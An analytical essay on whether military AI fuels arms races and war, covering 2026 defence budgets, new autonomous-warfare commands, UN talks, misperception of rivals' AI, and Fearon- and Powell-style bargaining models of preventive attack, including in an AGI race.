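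Wallace's spending test works poorly for a race in quality. Huntington found that such races do not normally raise military budgets, because new weapons replace old ones. Britain restarted its naval race with Germany, which Scharre cites as a classic arms race, when it launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906. Yet British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, so someone applying Wallace's test in 1909 might have concluded that there was no race.

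Recent budgets give mixed evidence of an arms race. For 2026 the Pentagon requested about $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, a little over 1 percent of a total of roughly $1 trillion. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre also put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", won by the military that makes the best use of the technology. AI's share of the budget has changed little since 2020. But an increase from $5 billion to $13.4 billion in six years is growth of about 18 percent a year, well within Wallace's range for an arms race. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the later one includes drones as well as research.

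Wallace's test concerns total military spending, on which the United States and China differ. In January 2026 President Trump called for a defence budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, an increase of about 50 percent. China's announced budget has been growing by about 7 percent a year, although many outside analysts think it spends more than it announces. On the official figures, only the United States would be increasing its spending fast enough to suggest an arms race, and AI would account for only part of that increase.

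Some of the pressure to spend is domestic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a national commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders, that called in 2021 for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The commission cited China's progress, so rivalry and commercial interest are hard to separate.

Altmann and Sauer were right that the technology would spread and that competition would speed up. The budgets do not establish their stronger claim, that each side's deployments would drive the other to larger ones. Scharre was right that AI takes a small share of military spending, but one would expect a small share from a race in software.

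### New commands and parallel programmes

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports his view that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", rather than any one type of drone. He wants to link soldiers, engineers and companies in fast cycles and to move spending decisions closer to front-line units.

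A Pentagon memo of 30 November requires a commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command to be chosen by 7 January 2027 and the command to begin operating by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, but under the memo Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. Each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army has already ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026).

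The command is clear evidence of an effort to compete in quality, specifically in the speed of improvement. Its mission also includes building "scalable, cost-effective" forces, so it is meant to compete in numbers too. It is weaker evidence of an action-reaction spiral, because Hegseth justified it by citing recent advances in drone warfare and AI targeting rather than a particular Chinese purchase. The earlier Replicator programme was more clearly a reaction to a rival, since the Pentagon aimed it at China's larger forces.

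China has comparable programmes. Its 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, and in April 2024 it created an Information Support Force to run the networks such warfare depends on. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025 it displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones. Like RAND, the Chinese military's newspaper has published a case for cheap swarms that is based on Lanchester's square law.

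Huntington expected separate groups working on the same problem to reach the same answer at about the same time, so parallel developments in two countries do not prove that either is reacting to the other. In Richardson's equations, a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to its rival. They are above zero only if each country would do less when its rival did less, which is untested because neither country has cut back.

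Huntington suggested that if a country in a race to build better weapons stopped innovating and spent its money on making more of its existing ones, it was probably preparing for war. This warning sign is harder to interpret with drones, because cheap ones are useful mainly in large numbers. But when a design may be out of date in three months, a government that expects peace has good reason to build factories and keep few finished drones, so a sudden increase in its stockpile would be more worrying than new factories.

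### Two more years in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting formal negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

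Support for restraint has grown. In 2017 Altmann and Sauer counted 19 governments in favour of a ban, although a ban is a stronger demand than binding rules. But most of the new supporters are not among the countries with the most advanced weapons, so their restraint would do little to slow a race between those countries.

The leading powers' opposition does not fit a pattern Huntington found. The stronger side in a race often proposes a freeze to make its lead permanent, as Britain did to Germany before 1914. A ban on autonomous weapons would instead take away whatever lead the United States has. A freeze would be little better for Washington, because nobody can count software well enough to set a ratio or easily check that a rival has stopped improving it.

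Cost is unlikely to persuade governments to stop competing in military software. Huntington thought that expense had been the strongest motive for ending arms races by agreement. Argentina and Chile limited their navies in 1902 because neither could afford to keep expanding them. The year before, the Chilean president had told an American diplomat that his country must either use its weapons or reduce them. Software puts much less strain on a budget, so a government is less likely to go to war because it can't afford to keep competing, but it also has less financial reason to agree to limits.

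The timetable is slow compared with the battlefield, where a cycle of two weeks to three months could take armies through between eight and 52 rounds of new drones and countermeasures in two years. A treaty that listed particular weapons might be out of date before anyone signed it. Altmann and Sauer therefore propose regulating a practice instead, as governments did in 1995 when they banned laser weapons designed to blind soldiers but not other lasers. A rule that a person must choose each target would still apply to new drones.

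## Do beliefs about a rival's military AI matter more than what it can do?

A government deciding whether to strike never knows the true values of F, S and p, so it acts on estimates. Beliefs about each side's weapons therefore help determine whether fighting starts, while the weapons' actual capabilities determine the losses once it does.

Suppose a government's true F is 80 and its S is 100, which gives a threshold of 0.8. Its leader has watched impressive trials of a new targeting program, thinks a surprise attack would cripple the enemy, and estimates F at 40. The leader's threshold is now 0.4, although neither side's forces have changed. If the leader puts the chance of an enemy attack at 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 50. The leader expects to lose only 40 by striking, so the government goes to war to save 10. It actually loses 80, which is 30 more than the expected loss from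 waiting.

Being unsure about F is less dangerous than being confidently wrong. A leader who thinks F is equally likely to be 40 or 120 can use the average, 80, and the threshold stays at 0.8. But a confident mistake by one government is enough to start a war, and if each of two governments independently has a 10 percent chance of making one, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent.

### Why outsiders misjudge military AI

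Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of what it can do are often imprecise. They expect governments to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, and warn that two sides might go to war, each expecting to win.

A drone's performance depends on its training data, its software and the conditions it operates in, and a photograph shows none of these. Even a captured drone may have outdated software, and tests in a desert may be a poor guide to its performance in a wet forest.

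A rival's computing power is another unknown. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, point out that a model may fail at a task with little computing power to reason with and succeed with more. An analyst who knew which model a rival's headquarters used would still have to guess how much computing power the headquarters could give it in a war.

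The national security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed were deeply uncertain about AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, thought AI's military effect would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorbed it, which is also hard for outsiders to see.

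Observers misjudged weapons by their appearance long before AI. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck, while American ships had superior missiles hidden in their hulls. Holmes is unsure whether China's newer destroyers, which resemble American ones, can match them. Software is even harder to judge by appearance, and even its owner can misjudge it, as the US Air Force did with its missile-recognition program.

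### Overrated first, undertrusted later

Horowitz's 2026 article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, links risky automation to doubts about second-strike capability and describes three stages of trust in a new technology. In the first stage, people expect more of the technology than it can deliver and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over their own better judgement. In 2003, false confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to attacks on friendly aircraft.

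Disappointment and accidents then produce a trust gap, in which the technology improves faster than its reputation. For example, leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready for use. In the last stage, called calibration, experience brings expectations into line with performance. Horowitz presents this as a simplified model and accepts that some products, such as DVD players, were never hyped.

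Overrating one's own AI is most dangerous when the AI is used for attack. Horowitz warns that a military that believes AI has given it a surveillance advantage may take more risks in a crisis. In the model, that military's estimate of F is too low. National leaders may be especially prone to overrating AI. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”* that people who see AI as humanlike are likely to mistake its predictions for considered judgements and defer to them when deciding whether to go to war.

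A government that overrates its own defences underestimates S and so feels less need to strike, though it may be complacent.

The trust gap reverses both effects. Officers who distrust their attack software overestimate F, which makes them more cautious. If they distrust their defences, they overestimate S, which lowers the threshold. With F at 80, raising the estimate of S from 100 to 125 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.64. They might also ignore a program that correctly identifies a warning as false, which would leave their estimate of p too high. Even so, Horowitz thinks a little distrust of missile-warning software may help protect against automation bias.

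Officers use their own military's systems regularly, so training and experience can correct their beliefs about them. They see a rival's systems only in parades, exercises and wars fought by others. A government could therefore learn to judge its own AI well and still overrate or underrate its rival's for years.

### Reasons to bluff and reasons to hide

Two governments could in principle settle a disagreement about their relative strength by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to misrepresent its private information about its forces and its willingness to fight, as Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that a surprise attack will work. Its rival discounts what it says, since a weak government could make the same boast as a strong one.

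In the earlier example, two states disputed territory worth 100, fighting cost each of them 20, and the odds of winning were even, so a deal was possible. If each instead thinks its secret software gives it an 80 percent chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. At least one must be badly mistaken, but neither can prove it is right without revealing the software.

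Similarly, before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because they were almost certain they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army's quality, and Japan might have ruined its war plan by revealing it.

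In Fearon's strict theory, fully rational governments with the same information would agree on who was likely to win, so their estimates can differ only if some information is secret. Agreement about military AI is harder than this theory implies, because two competent teams of analysts with full access to the same program could still disagree about how it would perform against an enemy trying to fool it.

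### The cost of showing a weapon

Demonstrating a weapon instead of boasting about it can make it useless, because some weapons stop working once the enemy understands them, as Green and Long (2017) explain in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. In the 1960s the United States was very successful at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of its tracking ability.

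A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, because an enemy that does not know about it will underestimate its own F. Revealing the weapon corrects the estimate, but only until the enemy finds a countermeasure.

Green and Long advise governments deciding whether to reveal a secret capability to consider whether they could replace it and how easily the enemy could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, in the early 1980s the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet command systems, including nuclear ones. Washington kept it secret, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. By contrast, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence conversations. It had other ways to gather intelligence, and the Soviet air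 defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Green and Long find the same pattern in peacetime competition more generally.

A government can sometimes reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it misleading technical information. In 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a working Soviet countermeasure. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that partial disclosure can lead a rival to spend money defending against a weapon it only partly understands.

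Secrecy can also mislead the side that keeps the secret. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform badly if its crews never practise with it under realistic conditions. Even in classified wargames, many American players lack clearance for the most secret programmes and must assume they will work, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust". A leader who relies on such games may have little basis for estimating F.

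Much military AI probably resembles CANOPY WING more than a tank, because revealing it helps the enemy counter it. If a program can find missile launchers under a certain kind of camouflage netting, an enemy who sees it demonstrated will know to change the netting. An army at peace has the most to lose from such a demonstration because it has no fresh images from a front to retrain the program on. Rivals may therefore know least about each other's AI just before a war, when accurate estimates would be most useful.

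### The belief in attack before 1914

Before the First World War, European armies strongly believed in attacking. French doctrine favored the offensive, and Germany planned to defeat France quickly before Russia could fully mobilize. A general who expects to win quickly by attacking will estimate a low F, and one who expects the enemy to do so will estimate a high S. Both estimates were badly wrong, despite some warning from the Russo-Japanese War, where European officers had seen machine guns and trenches in use. Many of them concluded that determined infantry could still break through.

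The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this faith the "cult of the offensive" in a 1984 article, which Fearon cites when discussing leaders' belief in the advantages of striking first. How far it caused the war is disputed. The cult had existed for years, and Europe had survived several crises without a general war, so it cannot by itself explain why war came in 1914. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, had also warned the Kaiser years earlier that a war would be long and exhausting. Fearon notes that an important school of historians, following Fritz Fischer, holds that Germany wanted the war. If so, German leaders could have chosen war without fearing a French or Russian attack.

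Leaders in July 1914 also misjudged one another's willingness to fight, which had little to do with weapons. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid the extent of his support for Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. As a result, Fearon argues, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

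The belief that attackers had the advantage therefore better explains why governments hurried once war seemed likely than why the crisis began. This effect was still serious, and it did not depend on the belief being true.

### How officials and officers judge military AI

CSIS tested the effect of uncertainty about a rival's AI in its 2023 crisis games. It recruited 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience to advise a fictional nuclear-armed state, Green, as its nuclear-armed rival, Purple, threatened Green's ally. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same facts, except that only one group knew how advanced Purple's AI was. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated in each of three rounds.

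| | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest responses chosen in round one | 10 | 4 |
| Mid-range responses chosen in round one | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Average level of escalation in round one | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Estimated risk of nuclear escalation | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Reply to widespread conventional strikes in round three | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional attack |

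Players who did not know about Purple's AI tried harder to contact Purple through diplomats, but also probed it more. After Purple attacked on a large scale, they hit back harder, partly to make up for what they did not know.

The last result is statistically significant, but it could be a false positive because CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. At the usual 5 percent standard, six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. The script also made Purple the attacker, so the games could not test whether ignorance would have led Green to strike first. CSIS compared knowledge with ignorance, so nobody in the games held a confident but false belief about Purple's AI.

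Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, examined whether people find a nuclear threat more convincing when a machine controls it. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague Russian warning to NATO. Some then read an explicit nuclear threat that left the launch decision to Vladimir Putin, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

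Respondents found both explicit threats more credible than the vague warning and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples gave some evidence that the automated threat was more credible or effective than Putin's own, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public also thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the researchers found no such effect among the MPs. The scenario stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, whereas a real government might have only Putin's word for it.

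Other studies found both too much trust and too little. Horowitz describes a survey from almost a decade ago in which soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when their capabilities were identical. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people monitoring a system did worse with a very reliable automated aid than with none. They missed problems that the aid did not flag and followed its advice even when better evidence contradicted it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it. If that holds for governments, the leaders who decide on war may trust military AI more than the officers who use it do.

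Secret advantages may also encourage aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) in which some groups of players had a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack.

### When overrating a rival leads to an early attack

Overestimating a rival's AI can make a government cautious, depending on what the government thinks the AI is good at. The table starts from the earlier example and uses invented errors.

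| What the government overrates | Believed F | Believed S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 100 | 0.8 |
| The rival's ability to attack | 80 | 160 | 0.5 |
| The rival's ability to defend itself and recover | 95 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Both, in proportion | 120 | 150 | 0.8 |

As with fast weapons, fear of a rival's attack gives a state reason to strike early only if the rival's forces seem easy to destroy before they attack. Otherwise, it is a reason to wait or make concessions. A general belief that the rival is formidable may not change how readily a state would strike first.

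A government that thinks its rival has superb attack software may also raise p, its estimate of the chance that the rival will strike. It may assume that the rival shares this view of the software and is tempted to use it. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.85, the government will strike even with a threshold of 0.8. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that fears of a first strike, even unjustified ones, could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

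Uncertainty about a rival's AI can favour peace. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that rivals who are unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive lead in AI, or would abuse one, should be easier to reassure than rivals who are convinced of it. A government that also advertises its ability to attack will find it harder to reassure them.

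## Do temporary leads in military AI tempt states to attack?

A temporary lead in military AI can tempt either side to attack. The leader may want to use its advantage before its rival catches up, and a government that is falling behind may want to fight before the gap widens. Either attack would be preventive rather than preemptive. The temptation arises because a promise of restraint is hardest to believe when the government making it is growing stronger and will have more to gain later by breaking it.

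In the model of striking and waiting, an expected decline raises G, the loss from a standoff that ends without an attack, because peace now leads to worse terms later. With F at 60 and S at 100, raising G from 0 to 30 lowers the strike threshold from 0.6 to 0.43. If leaders expect decline to raise G to 70, which is more than F, striking looks better than waiting even when they are sure that nobody will attack them.

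### Promises that a rising state cannot keep

Secret information is one reason bargaining fails. Fearon identified another, called a commitment problem, which can lead to war even when both governments agree about the likely winner. No court can hold a state to a bargain, so a state that has grown stronger can demand better terms. A declining state may therefore attack even if it never expects to be invaded, because it fears the terms it would have to accept later.

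Suppose two states dispute a gas field whose output is worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war now would settle who gets it in both. Here p is the declining state's chance of winning a war now, rather than the chance of an enemy attack. Its chance of winning in the second period is q, and a war costs it c. If it waits, it can at best have the whole field in the first period. In the second, its stronger rival need offer only as much as it could get by fighting:

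Value of attacking now = 2p − c

Best value of waiting = 1 + (q − c)

The table sets c at 0.1.

| Chance of winning now (p) | Chance of winning later (q) | Value of attacking now | Best value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | Attack |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Attack |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Wait |

In the first row, a deal could leave both states better off than war. If the declining state received 0.9 in each period, it would get 1.8 in total, compared with 1.7 from attacking. The rising state would get 0.2, compared with 0.1 from war after subtracting its own war cost of 0.1. But in the second period the rising state could expect 0.6 from a war (a 70 percent chance of winning, minus the cost), so it would no longer accept 0.1. The declining state can foresee this and attacks while it is still strong.

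The result in the second row depends on how hard the rising state bargains. If it were willing to concede 0.6 in the second period to avoid war, which is the most it could credibly promise, waiting would be worth 1.6 to the declining state, which would then not attack. In the first row, the largest credible concession would raise the value of waiting only to 1.4.

The general condition in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from peace. That surplus is what is left of the prize after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. A small shift does not lead to war because the rising state can compensate the declining state with concessions now. If the shift is slow, the rising state has time to make a series of concessions. A government that does not expect to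 decline has no reason to attack early.

A short decline also does less harm than a permanent one. If the new balance will last indefinitely, and both states care about the distant future nearly as much as the present, Powell's condition becomes:

(fall in the chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d

Here d is the share of the prize's value that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, a permanent fall of more than 0.11 leads to war, so the fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would now be enough. If war destroys half or more, no fall is large enough.

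Powell finds the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks. A government that negotiates when it could have struck first gives its enemy the chance to strike first instead, which shifts the balance against it within days or hours. Two rivals with exposed drone depots therefore have a commitment problem too, because each might gain by breaking a promise not to strike.

Powell also describes a reason to attack that does not depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival may require new weapons every year, and a war that removes the threat may look cheaper than paying for them forever. For example, a war that costs 60 looks better than spending 5 a year for 20 years, which totals 100. Drones and their countermeasures go out of date quickly, so an arms race in them could create this incentive, although cheap software would limit the spending.

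### When leaders used a lead and when they held back

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Officials knew this monopoly would end, and some Americans called for a preventive war. President Truman publicly rejected the idea in 1950.

The American atomic monopoly was less useful than it looked. The United States had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 a military committee led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself force a surrender or seriously weaken the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in 1953, so the government believed it had more time than it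 did. If p was really 0.6 and q was 0.5, waiting was much better than attacking. Moral objections and the fear of losing allies also favored waiting, so this case cannot show which reason mattered most.

Governments in other cases faced a similar decline and made different choices.

| Government | Change it expected | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Its fleet would fall from about 70 percent of American strength to about 30 percent by 1944 | Attacked the United States |
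| Israel, 1956 | Egypt would learn to use a large delivery of Soviet-bloc jets and tanks | Attacked, with British and French help |
| United States, 1964 | China would test its first atomic bomb | Considered an attack but decided against it |
| Israel, 1981 | Iraq would complete a reactor that might help it build a bomb | Destroyed the reactor from the air |

Both full-scale wars began when a large shift in power seemed likely within a few years, but the attackers also had other motives. Japan was running out of oil, and Israel faced Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran to its ships. In 1981 Israel could hope to remove the threat with a single raid, and Iraq could do little to retaliate. In the model a war settles the matter, but after the raid Iraq went on to pursue a bomb in secret.

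The commitment problem also explains some wars badly. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that in Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising state has every reason to stay at peace until it is stronger, yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Japan's naval estimates suggest that a country can be rising by one measure and falling by another, which may explain the discrepancy. But this makes the theory harder to test, because an analyst who knows that a country attacked can usually find some measure by which it was about to decline.

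### Can military AI shift the balance fast enough?

The size of a lead depends on how far the leader can spread a new technology through its forces before its rival follows. Suppose new targeting software would raise an army's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 once every unit could use it, but equipping and training the units takes five years. If the rival starts two years later and works at the same speed, the leader's chance peaks at 0.62 and is back to 0.5 by the seventh year. In the two-period model, that fall is too small to justify an attack. If the leader could equip its whole force before the rival began, its chance would reach 0.8, and the fall from there to 0.5 would be large enough to justify one.

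Autonomous weapons come closest to the second case because their owner can update them so quickly, at least until a rival copies the software. But Fearon doubts that good ideas become military power so fast. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he writes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions, many contested by people with different interests. Using the swarm in operations would take thousands more. These delays give a rival time to adapt.

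An army that is slow to master new weapons can also invite attack. Israel attacked Egypt after Egypt's new weapons had arrived but before its forces could use them well. An army that has publicly ordered 100,000 drones but trained few of its crews has alarmed its rival before it can defend itself any better.

Countermeasures shorten leads further. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's new drones in less time than a government usually needs to prepare for a major war. Fearon adds that hacking makes any complex operation less certain, because commanders cannot tell whether an enemy is already inside their systems. If both sides worry about this, each has a mild reason not to attack. But if only one side could find and remove hidden intrusions while disabling the other's communications, its conventional forces might gain a large advantage, at least for a time.

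Recent fighting suggests that even a large lead may not bring victory. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed in that war despite the help of AI. The war shows that hitting thousands of targets is different from achieving a war's aims, but it is a poor test of AI alone because air campaigns have often disappointed their planners.

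Fearon credits an early lead in drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan had wanted the territory back since the 1990s, so it probably attacked because the drones gave it an opportunity rather than because it feared decline. Fearon expects leads in military AI to be most useful in this kind of war, against an opponent without nuclear weapons or over territory that is not vital to either side. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable US forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that could not count on keeping such an advantage would have a reason to use it soon.

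Keeping progress in military AI secret reduces the temptation to attack for the side that is falling behind, but not for the side that is ahead. A rival that does not know about new software has no reason to attack before the software spreads. The leader knows what it has, or thinks it does, and may also know that the secret will not last.

Nuclear weapons limit what either side can gain. North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A nuclear-armed state that falls behind in drones may lose influence, but it can still protect its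 most important interests, so it has less to fear from waiting.

### General AI as the extreme case

The largest shift that strategists discuss would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Burdette and Demelash (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they examined three scenarios for how a race to build it might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability of war to be low, but higher for a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than for a war to prevent one.

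The two-period model suggests one reason for the difference. A state that already has a monopoly may start with p at 0.9 and expect it to fall to 0.5, so attacking is worth more than waiting. A state trying to stop a rival's monopoly may start at 0.5, and over two periods even a fall to 0.1 does not make attacking better than waiting. But the second state's case for attacking becomes much stronger if the monopoly would last for decades.

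Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables from the version RAND published. They are the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, how much they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last includes an expectation that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger, which is the commitment problem. According to the same version, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country. Slow adoption by armies and industries lowers the risk, because a government that is behind can still hope to catch up.

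In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a July 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak conclude that AI probably won't cause the next big war. Mueller writes in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that, for AI to cause such a war, it would have to give leaders a motive to use force, and they would also have to conclude that force would work at an acceptable cost. Many warnings about AI and war focus on the motive. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use, in which case attacking them would be counterproductive.

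Others see more danger. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a lead of several months could give one state a massive advantage and prompt its rival to strike its AI infrastructure. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. No outside power could make a country with a decisive advantage keep its earlier promises, so its rivals might prefer to fight before it gained one. Delaney puts the chance that a country would gain such an advantage by developing superintelligence alone at more than 50 percent. A reader who had looked into the same question replied that the chance was below 10 percent, because disarming a nuclear rival would be very hard.

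The disagreement is largely about what the technology could do. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assumes that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States developed superintelligence and no other country came close. But it adds that being a week behind would not by itself have that result, because the effect depends on the size of the gap. Fearon argues that even a very wide gap would leave nuclear retaliation possible, because nobody could test a disarming strike beforehand and a threatened state could hide weapons in places that missile defences do not cover. This gives a leader strong reason to doubt that a first strike would work, but it is a weaker guarantee that a frightened rival will not overestimate the danger.

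Analysts also disagree about whether speed is dangerous. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk lies in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it encourages governments and companies to neglect safety. Powell's model also supports concern about speed, but because a rapid shift leaves less time for concessions. Kreps's argument would hold only if openness convinced both sides that the shift would be small.

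Even a government that wanted to stop a rival might not be able to. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would be unreliable, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers who have seen no evidence of a decisive advantage may dismiss the idea as science fiction. That skepticism would weaken if AI gave one side a dramatic military success. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that appears harmless.

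These objections apply less to sabotage, hacking or the assassination of researchers. Such attacks can require few enough resources to be worth trying even if they will probably fail, and Mueller notes that an attacker who expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. But these attacks would be less likely to end a rival's programme, and a series of them could still start a larger conflict, particularly if the victim blamed the wrong country.

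The RAND version of Burdette and Demelash's paper recommends that governments spread out their data centres, harden them and build spares to make a preventive attack less worthwhile. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose more broadly that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances in AI as well as attacks on its own industry. They regard the belief in a lasting first-mover advantage as a danger in itself. A government that expects to survive a rival's lead in AI has less reason to attack to prevent it.

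None of this would bind a leading state to use its power with restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* finds that if a rival is already convinced the United States would abuse a decisive lead, reassuring it might require technical breakthroughs. Delaney suggests reliable lie detection for leaders, or AI systems that would refuse to help their own government disempower other countries. A suspicious rival would need to be able to verify that either one worked. A secure ability to retaliate is a more familiar protection, and it limits what a stronger state can take even if that state breaks its promises.
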